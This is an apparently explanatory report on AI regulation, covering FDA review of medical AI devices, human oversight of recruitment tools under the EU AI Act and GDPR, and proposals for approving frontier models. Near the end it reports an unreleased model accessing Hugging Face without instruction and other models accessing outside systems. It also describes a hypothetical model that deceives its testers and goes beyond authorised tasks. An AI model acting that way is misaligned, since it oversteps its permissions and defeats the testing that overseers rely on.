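The FDA asks makers to test an update against both the latest version and the original, which prevents a gradual decline in performance. If the intensive care monitor detects 90% of cases and the agreed margin lets an update lose two percentage points, five updates, each compared only with the version before it, could lower detection to 80%.

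If an update fails its tests and the maker cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and withhold the update. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can have seized.

The FDA does not intend to re-examine updates that follow the plan, so the maker judges its own tests, but it cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results. This is a sensible compromise, although the FDA's examples focus on the software and include little about its users. Testing the model alone would not show whether an update that halves the monitor's false alarms makes nurses take the remaining ones more seriously or makes them less watchful when the monitor is silent.

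### What review has missed

Most makers have tested their devices only on old data. Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University (2021) read the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices it authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 126 devices reported only retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals had already collected. None of the 54 devices the researchers considered high-risk had a reported prospective study, in which researchers plan the test first and then follow patients, as in the IDx-DR trial. The summaries for 93 devices did not report an evaluation at more than one site.

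Testing at only one site is a problem because a model can learn patterns that hold only there. In 2018, John Zech, Eric Oermann and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two sources. It scored 0.93 on new images from the same sources but 0.82 on images from a third hospital system. About 34% of the images from one source showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other, and the researchers showed that a model could tell almost perfectly where an image came from. A model can therefore score well partly by recognising the hospital. This was a research model, not an authorised product, but a regulator who saw results only from the original hospitals could not have discovered the problem.

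A larger study, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, covered 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2023. John Lin and colleagues found that nearly half of the summaries did not describe the design of the maker's study, and only six reported a randomised trial. The FDA sees confidential material that the summaries leave out, so its reviewers may have known more. Hospitals choosing a product usually have only the summary and whatever the maker tells them.

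In the same journal and year, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues counted recalls among 950 AI devices. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical testing tended to have more recalls. This pattern does not prove that a trial would have caught the faults, and a recall may involve only a software correction. But so many faults appeared in the first year that it is reasonable to suspect longer testing would have found some of them.

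Generative AI will be harder to examine because its makers cannot test it against a fixed list of possible answers. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a two-stage approach. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, makers would first test a system's competence on benchmarks and then confirm it in clinical use, with monitoring after sale in proportion to the risk. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people want to go further and regulate such systems more like health professionals than devices.

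### Is the delay worth it?

IDx-DR had been on sale in Europe since 2013, five years before the FDA authorised it. The early version was probably less accurate, but the wait still did harm. In the part of the trial that did not deliberately recruit people with poorly controlled diabetes, about 19% of participants had more than mild disease. Among 1,000 similar patients who would otherwise go without an examination, about 194 would have it, and the system would flag about 169 of them. It would also send about 75 others to a specialist unnecessarily. Each year of delay leaves those 169 people undiagnosed, although some would have missed the specialist's appointment.

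In October 2025, the radiology company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes the company's complaint of an "innovation gap" between the United States and other countries. Under the proposal, makers with an earlier clearance would have planned their own post-sale monitoring instead of applying for each new product.

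The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. Its reply, which Carey summarises in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, contains some of the best evidence for review. The agency looked at every clearance for one type of computer-aided software over several years and found that it had first put every application on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applications came from companies that already had a similar product on the market. The holds show that experienced makers regularly submit evidence that an outside reviewer finds inadequate, though not that the products were dangerous.

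Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a device became less safe or effective. The FDA replied that they often cannot, because nobody may know a patient's true condition when the software gives its answer. On a screening mammogram, for instance, a radiologist may need a biopsy to find out whether the software's alarm was right. In effect, the FDA refused to accept human oversight as a replacement for its own review.

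Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption. The matter may still be open, since *CDRH New* (2026), the log of FDA's device centre, lists another notice about the exemption on 16 September.

How long a review should delay a product depends heavily on what patients would have without it. The tenth detection aid for chest X-rays can wait a few months with little harm, because hospitals can buy one of the other nine. Delay does the most harm with a product like IDx-DR, which reaches people who would otherwise go unexamined, but a bad product would also do the most damage to them. For IDx-DR, the FDA required a strong trial and then reviewed the application faster under a programme for breakthrough devices, according to University of Iowa Research Park (2018).

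### How EU law combines two sets of rules

In the EU, notified bodies do the reviewing that the FDA does in the US. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher, and a notified body must certify devices in those classes. Because the device needs this outside check, its AI is also high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

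The maker follows a single procedure, the one for medical devices. Once the AI Act's rules for regulated products apply, in August 2028, the notified body will check compliance with them in the same assessment. The maker can combine the paperwork into one technical file and one declaration of conformity. Device law already requires clinical evidence and risk management, and the AI Act adds more specific duties on training data, logging and human oversight. The Act also has a counterpart to the American change control plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, it does not need a new assessment for changes that the maker specified in advance and that the first assessment covered.

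Article 14 of the Act requires that someone can interpret a system's output and override it. This will be awkward to apply to systems like IDx-DR, which are meant to give a reliable answer where no specialist is available. A family doctor can refer a patient whom the system has cleared, or stop using the system, but she may not be able to tell from the photograph whether the system was right. The notified body will have to decide whether this counts as effective oversight.

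## Running human oversight once the system is in use

A provider can test how well people oversee a recruitment tool under stated conditions, but the employer that buys the tool sets the conditions in which recruiters use it. The employer decides how many files each recruiter reads, whether anyone checks her work, and what happens to her if she stops the tool.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk reliably. She must know enough to see what is wrong and what would help, and she must have the power to change the situation. She must also be able to control her own conduct, including keeping her attention on the task. Finally, she needs what they call "fitting intentions", meaning she wants to reduce the risk.

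### How workplaces meet or lose the four conditions

Courts in the Basque Country use a score that predicts severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret it, and some followed it without question. Overseers may also need facts that the system doesn't have. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, describes an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late. He had a dentist's appointment, but a manager who sees only the algorithm's data probably won't correct the mistake.

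Overseers can have a working override and still lack the power to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but they had too much work and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

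Overseers' control over their own conduct depends heavily on the job. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer lacks it if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Exhaustion has the same effect. The EDPS describes content moderators who must judge violent images within seconds, often without psychological support.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how oversight can fail when reviewers have the wrong intentions. The scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, and the EDPS says they had the understanding and the theoretical power to override them. But management's targets rewarded issuing more notices, and many employees passed them on without a proper review. A recruiter can face a milder version of this conflict if she must fill a job quickly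 and protect applicants from unfair treatment.

The four conditions are useful because a failure to meet each one needs a different remedy. More training would not have helped a Polish adviser whose manager had banned overrides. But the conditions don't predict how many errors an overseer will catch, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how well she must meet them in a given job.

### What the employer has to set up

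Some of this will become a legal duty for employers in December 2027. Deployers must assign trained overseers with sufficient authority and give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must tell applicants that a high-risk system is making, or helping to make, decisions about them. This will make complaints easier because rejected applicants will at least know that software played a part.

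Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and does not mention workload, targets or reprisals. The "necessary support" it requires could mean enough time for each file, but an employer might take it to mean only access to a help desk.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is much more specific. It addresses the EU's own institutions and is not a formal test of compliance, but DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, recommends it to companies too. For the two recruiters, its main items might look like this:

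| Item on the checklist | What the employer could do |
|---|---|
| Defined tasks | State in each recruiter's job description that she may override the tool |
| Training on known failures | Have her practise on real past errors, and repeat the training after an update |
| Authority to stop without reprisal | Let either recruiter halt the tool alone, and never penalise her for a false alarm |
| Workload limit | Give each recruiter at most 65 files a day |
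| Planted errors | Add five invented applications a day to the files they review |
| Sampling of logs | Have someone check a dozen random outputs a day |
| Escalation | Name a manager who settles disagreements between recruiters, or between a recruiter and a very confident output |
| Practice without the system | Have recruiters regularly judge some files before they see the tool's answer |

A workload limit works only if the tool holds the files that recruiters haven't yet reviewed. If it marks 500 outputs as uncertain one day and the recruiters can review 130, it has to hold the other 370 letters. Otherwise the limit keeps the recruiters from being overloaded, but 370 applicants receive letters that no one has reviewed.

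Planting errors in live work is risky, which is why the Spanish agency AESIA would confine them to test environments. The EDPS accepts them where they don't harm anyone or distract the overseers. Airports already use software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage, and the screener learns at once whether she caught them. An invented job applicant is also fairly safe, provided the software removes her before she takes a real person's interview. Five invented applicants a day would give the employer about 100 results a month. If the recruiters caught 60, their true catch rate for such errors would probably be between 50% and 70%. Planting errors would also make errors more common, which should help the recruiters stay alert.

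The checklist suggests, for example, sampling 10% of the logs. For this tool that would be 100 outputs a day, and checking them at ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours, more than the two recruiters' combined working day. A fixed number is more sensible, because the precision of the result depends mainly on the number of outputs checked and hardly at all on their share of the total. A dozen a day comes to about 750 in three months, enough to estimate a 4% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

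### Reading the override rate

The easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of the system's outputs that overseers change. The EDPS suggests reporting it to management together with the share of errors that overseers detect. Managers may be tempted to use the override rate alone, because they can calculate it without anyone establishing the right answers.

If the recruitment tool is wrong in 4% of cases and the recruiters override 2%, they change 20 outputs a day while the tool makes 40 errors. Even if every override corrects a real error, they catch only half. They could also have caught none, if all 20 overrides hit correct outputs. Each correct override removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error, so at the end of the day

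errors left = 40 + overrides − 2 × errors caught

The same override rate is therefore compatible with very different results:

| Overrides per 1,000 outputs | Most errors they can have caught, of 40 | Errors left at best | Errors left at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

With an override rate of 4%, equal to the tool's error rate, the recruiters could have corrected every error, doubled the number of errors, or done anything in between. At 8%, at least half of their overrides must be wrong, so they cannot have reduced the total.

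A higher rate can also belong to the worse arrangement. In the earlier example, recruiters who hurried through all 1,000 outputs made 72 overrides and left 64 errors. When they reviewed only the 125 uncertain outputs, they made 20 overrides and left 30. Anyone comparing the two rates, 7.2% and 2%, might conclude that the second arrangement had made them careless. (Those 20 overrides are also 16% of the outputs they actually read, so a reported rate means little without its denominator.)

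The formula implies that overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. An employer can check this by having an experienced recruiter review them. Suppose she reviews a week's 100 overrides and judges 70 right and 30 wrong. If the tool made its usual 200 errors that week, the overrides corrected 70 of them (35%) and added 30 new ones, leaving 160. The employer still needs the random sample to confirm that the tool's error rate is still 4% and to find out what kinds of error the recruiters miss.

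Comparing override rates is more informative than looking at a single rate. If the software divides files between the two recruiters at random and one overrides 20 out of 500 while the other overrides 1 out of 500, at least one of them is probably doing the job badly. A sudden fall in the rate may mean that an update improved the tool or that the recruiters have stopped checking its output. DLA Piper adds that a high rate may reflect a poorly calibrated system, a confusing interface or bad training. It also recommends tracking successful appeals, which reveal errors that overseers missed, although only in cases where people complain.

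### When to suspend the system and report an incident

Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think, even without proof, that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If the danger comes from ignoring the instructions, the deployer is already breaking a separate duty to follow them.

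The Act defines a *serious incident* as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The deployer must report such an incident immediately to the provider, and then to any importer or distributor and the authorities. In the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the provider's own reporting duties pass to the deployer, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 30* by the law firm Freshfields.

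The provider must report an incident once it has established that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines, which run from when the provider or deployer learns of the incident. The general deadline is 15 days, but it is ten days if someone has died, and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that is widespread across the EU. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The page lists 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the duty probably has little practical effect until the other high-risk rules apply.

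For the recruitment tool, the most likely serious incident is discrimination. The faulty update that rejects everyone with a foreign degree, for example, might unlawfully discriminate on grounds of ethnic origin. The employer should stop using the tool as soon as it discovers the fault, keep the logs and call the provider the same day. The provider will want to remove the update at once, but until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could hamper a later investigation. It can avoid most of this conflict by saving an exact copy of the faulty version before repairing the one in use.

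Wrongful rejections are hard to notice, and an employer that notices one must report a problem that could lead to claims against itself. Authorities are therefore likely to hear about only a fraction of these rejections.

### When a change requires a new assessment

An employer may keep the same tool for years while the provider updates it and the employer's staff change its settings. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, even if the same customer keeps using the system. Under the Commission's *Recital 128*, this covers a new intended purpose and any change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture. Planned changes to systems that continue to learn remain exempt.

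*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies these rules to a retailer's hiring tool. The provider had assessed the tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs.

| Change | Is a new assessment needed? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it for promotions, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds analysis of video recordings | Probably, if the first assessment did not anticipate this |
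| The retailer uses it for every advertised job | Unclear, because the function is the same but the tool affects more people |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Unclear unless planned, because results may shift between groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, because the risks may change although the code does not |
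| The provider replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

Schnurr notes that the provider has a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment, because so much depends on it. A broad assessment costs more at the start but lets customers make more changes later. If the assessment is narrow, a retailer that substantially modifies the tool may become the provider and have to do the new assessment.

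Looking at systems one by one can miss some risks. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to detect deterioration afterwards. The second system uses the first system's scores to set its alarm thresholds. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but shifts its scores, so the second may raise its alarms at the wrong time. This can happen without either system undergoing a substantial modification.

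I think the rules also have a gap on human oversight. If an employer cuts the time for each file from seven minutes to 50 seconds, or replaces experienced recruiters with trainees, that would not normally count as a modification because the software stays the same, although it could do more harm than a new model. The EDPS checklist covers part of this gap by having organisations review their oversight procedures after every update, since old training may no longer fit the system. Employers would do well to repeat the review when they change the overseers or their workload.

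### Real and token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to hiring. With some exceptions, it forbids fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, so employers have a reason to exaggerate what their human reviewers do. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it sound safer, without evidence that the person has any effect.

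European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2018. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* explains that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023 to drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that the employees' part was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. In practice, an employer has to be able to prove that its reviewers were capable of a real review.

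In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 of the GDPR to some scores that one company produces and another uses. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it, and the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants on its own account and sells the scores to employers. It applies less clearly to a provider that runs the tool on an employer's behalf, because the employer is then normally responsible for the data processing.

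The German court's finding amounts to a very low override rate, so such a rate can count as evidence in court, but it is ambiguous. An external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Officers could have agreed that often because they accepted the recommendations without thinking, or because they checked carefully and the system was usually right.

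Regulators therefore also look at working conditions. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, asks whether reviewers have authority, training, independence, information and time. A reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day would have to read 21 pages a minute, so her involvement cannot be real. A cap on how many decisions she may dispute also counts against the employer. Under the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance, a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider anything beyond the algorithm's data. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

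This is a problem for the arrangement that leaves the fewest errors. If the recruiters concentrate on 125 uncertain cases and a dozen others, the tool alone decides on more than 850 applicants a day. Those it rejects have a strong argument that Article 22 applies. The employer would then need an exception, most likely that automation is necessary for entering into a contract. The 2018 guidelines allow this for an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one position, but an employer that receives 1,000 a day spread over many jobs has a weaker case. Even with the exception, every rejected applicant could ask for a human to intervene.

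In November 2025, the Commission proposed to loosen this condition, separately from the amendments to the AI Act. A fully automated decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Employers could more easily assign recruiters where they catch the most errors, but people would have a weaker claim to have a human consider their case. The Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, when it held that people can demand an intelligible account of how an automated decision used their data. The Dutch authority has since drafted guidance on such explanations (PPC Land, *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*, 2026).

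### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They failed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. "Pilot error" accurately describes part of this, but investigators also found that the pilots lacked adequate training for such a situation.

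After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber's poor safety management had also contributed to the crash, and only she faced a criminal penalty.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions help to decide such cases. In their account, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has enough power, knowledge and control over her own conduct. A recruiter with 50 seconds per file is therefore not responsible for missing an error that takes five minutes to find. The manager who set her workload may well be, since several people can share responsibility for the same harm. (They warn against treating this as a definition of legal responsibility, which varies between areas of law.)

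Overseers should not be protected from all blame, because people who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention. But accountability can also weaken oversight. For instance, a recruiter who has to justify only her overrides may become reluctant to override the system. It would be fairer to judge her on whether she followed a workable procedure than on whether an error got through.

The EDPS wants organisations to look for the root cause of every failure. If an overseer misses an alert, for example, the organisation should find out how many other alerts she was handling and whether the procedure specified what to do. An employer investigating itself may still prefer to blame a recruiter rather than the manager who bought the tool.

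Laux's proposal of *institutionalised distrust* addresses that problem. He borrows the idea from democratic theory, where institutions earn trust by assuming that people in power may be biased or incompetent and by putting checks on them. The EDPS lists six principles, which an employer could apply to the recruitment tool as follows:

- **Justification:** it publishes its reasons for using the tool and what it expects to gain.
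- **Periodic mandates:** the people who audit the oversight serve for a limited time, so that they don't grow too close to the provider or the management.
- **Collective decisions:** more than one person judges whether the oversight works.
- **Limited competence:** each overseer has a narrow task, and the manager who chose the tool does not audit it.
- **Accountability in law:** applicants can challenge the result in court.
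- **Transparency:** it discloses how the oversight works and how well it did in tests.

These checks would have made it harder to run Robodebt on targets for the number of notices. They also cost money, and regular rotation removes auditors just as they become good at the job. A firm with two recruiters would struggle to staff such a system alone, so it would need an outside auditor or a service shared with other employers. Distrust may also fail if everyone in the organisation shares the same prejudice. The EDPS cites evidence of this, and the hiring professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study were reluctant to challenge their employers' guidelines. Another reviewer from the same company may then provide no further check, so the outside auditor and the applicant's right to sue matter most.

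## Whether the most capable general-purpose models should need approval

The provider of a recruitment tool may build it on a *general-purpose model*, which another company has trained to write text and code and do other tasks for millions of customers. The FDA could examine IDx-DR because the system had one intended use and its software stayed fixed during the trial. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so an examiner can't list in advance everything it should get right.

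These models also change after release. Developers update them, and customers connect them to other software or *fine-tune* them, which means training them further on new data. If a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can alter a copy, and the copies can't be recalled.

Some harm arises before a model goes on sale. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), a press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, describes an unreleased OpenAI model that accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human instruction. It took several days for anyone to identify the model as responsible. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also inadvertently accessed other people's systems. A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would not have covered either company's tests.

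### Carpenter and Ezell's analysis

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell conclude for four reasons that an approval regime simply copied from medicine would be a poor fit for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

The regulator would first have to define the product. A drug is a particular molecule, but the product here could be the model's weights, the chatbot built around them or each customer's adapted version. Responsibility is also split among the company that trains the model, the one that adapts it and the one that puts it to use, so the company that holds the approval may control few of the steps that lead to harm.

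A model can also harm people who never used it, for example by helping somebody write a computer worm. A bad drug, by contrast, mostly injures those who take it, so a trial with a few hundred volunteers limits the damage.

Their remaining reason is *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning that nobody knows even the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the regulator should approve the model. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is $100 billion and the regulator should refuse. A drug trial can narrow such a range, but experts may keep disagreeing by a factor of ten about the chance of a disaster that has never happened, however many tests they run.

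Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. They think better evaluation methods would remove some of the obstacles, and that regulators could learn from lighter forms of AI regulation first. The FDA's powers grew in stages. In 1937, an American company tested a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, the law that followed in 1938 made firms submit evidence of safety but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. A 1962 law extended the deadline to 180 days and also required proof that the drug worked.

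*Certified Safe* takes its procedure mainly from the way the FAA, the US aviation regulator, certifies aircraft:

1. Before training a model that will use more than a set amount of computation, the developer applies for permission. It supplies a timeline, estimates of what the model will be able to do at each stage, and proof of its security.
2. During training, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
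3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions under which the developer may release it and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

Starting the approval process before training addresses theft and accidents inside the company, which approval at the point of sale would miss. It also means a company needs the government's permission to do research. The second step assumes that the regulator can write a complete list of requirements, but *Certified Safe* itself counts writing one among the main unsolved problems.

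As evidence for its model, *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad in aircraft that the FAA had certified.

### From "FDA for AI" to a voluntary review

In early May 2026, the New York Times reported that President Trump was considering a government veto over new models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) attacked the idea, arguing that the FDA's approval process had held back promising medicines. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models that create security vulnerabilities should be released to the public only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) names Anthropic's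 Mythos as the kind of system he had in mind. Mythos had shown that frontier models could seriously threaten computer security.

The draft order was much weaker than the remark. Tech Policy Press found that it made participation voluntary for companies, and that its only mandatory provision concerned prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Trump still cancelled the signing on 21 May, an hour before it was due, because the order might slow innovation. The final version cut the government's review from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft.

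Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order sets no pass mark and no penalty for a bad result, and section 3(c) says that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to the law firm King & Spalding.

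Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), asked whether the government might use the voluntary review to extract concessions. Events soon provided a partial answer. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that when Anthropic widened access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not enforce such a rule, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable returned weeks later, after private negotiations, with tighter safeguards. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

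By July the government had in effect held back models from two companies through measures that the June order does not provide for. It used export controls against Anthropic and, reportedly, a request to OpenAI.

### What the AI companies proposed

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June, would make developers submit frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, faults the plan mainly because CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a result. The plan relies on liability to punish severe harm afterwards, but Khan notes that it covers liability in a single principle. Even a well-drafted liability rule would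 face Shavell's problem that a firm may be unable to pay for the worst harm it causes.

On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something much closer to approval. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft. A qualified outsider would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release. Anthropic's detailed framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026). Evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder. This would fix a weakness of the EU's notified bodies, which providers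 normally choose and pay.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) review AI models. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain is probably only a few years away. Claims Journal (2026) reports that independent technical experts would review the models and the industry would pay. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), or at least 30 days before according to Fortune (2026). Once the tests had been shown to work, the review could become compulsory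 for any model distributed in the United States.

Days later, it emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator, which would report to the SEC. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Claims Journal reported that it was unclear what the regulator would test or who would fund it.

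The administration next produced another voluntary document, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

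In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and would let the government block risky training as well as release. It would also set a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to *AI*, a technology blog post by Parekh (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait for itself and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

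| Plan | Who decides on release | On what evidence | How fast | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | The developer | Classified tests of cyber ability, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days' access | Nothing under the order itself |
| OpenAI, June | The developer | Compulsory CAISI tests for severe risks | By a deadline, after which the developer may release | CAISI cannot block release, but the developer may be liable for harm |
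| Amodei, June | The government | Outside tests for four dangers | No period stated in the essay | The government can block or reverse release |
| Hassabis, July | The developer at first, possibly the new body later | Tests for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities | About 30 days | No penalty at first, possibly exclusion from the US market later |
| Treasury, July | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
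| Amodei, November | The government could block risky training | Risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the company | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | The company may not proceed |

### The bills in Congress

Congress had not required approval for frontier models by early December 2026. The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* (2026) lists it as under deliberation.

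The bill would license examiners rather than models. A developer covered by it would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk of any incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer followed its framework. For the very largest developers, organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether the framework was good enough and prescribe corrections. But the developer would still decide whether to release a model, as set out in its framework, so this is ordinarily not approval in Carpenter and Ezell's sense.

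The licensed organisations would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The same calculation gave both answers in the $50 billion example, and the bill leaves the organisations to propose a method for it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, comes closer to requiring approval. It would forbid companies to release an advanced model without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme, but release would not depend on a good result.

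Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, as Parekh points out, so the sponsors of any new bill will face different committees, though the president will be the same.

### What a company's own release check can catch

Even without an approval law, a developer can test its own model and decide not to release it. Suppose a model does badly in alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developer and users intend, a few weeks before its planned release. It deceives its testers and goes beyond the tasks they have authorised, so the developer shelves it.

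A model's developer has advantages over any outside examiner. Its staff know how they trained the model, can test it at any stage, and can start on a replacement the same day.

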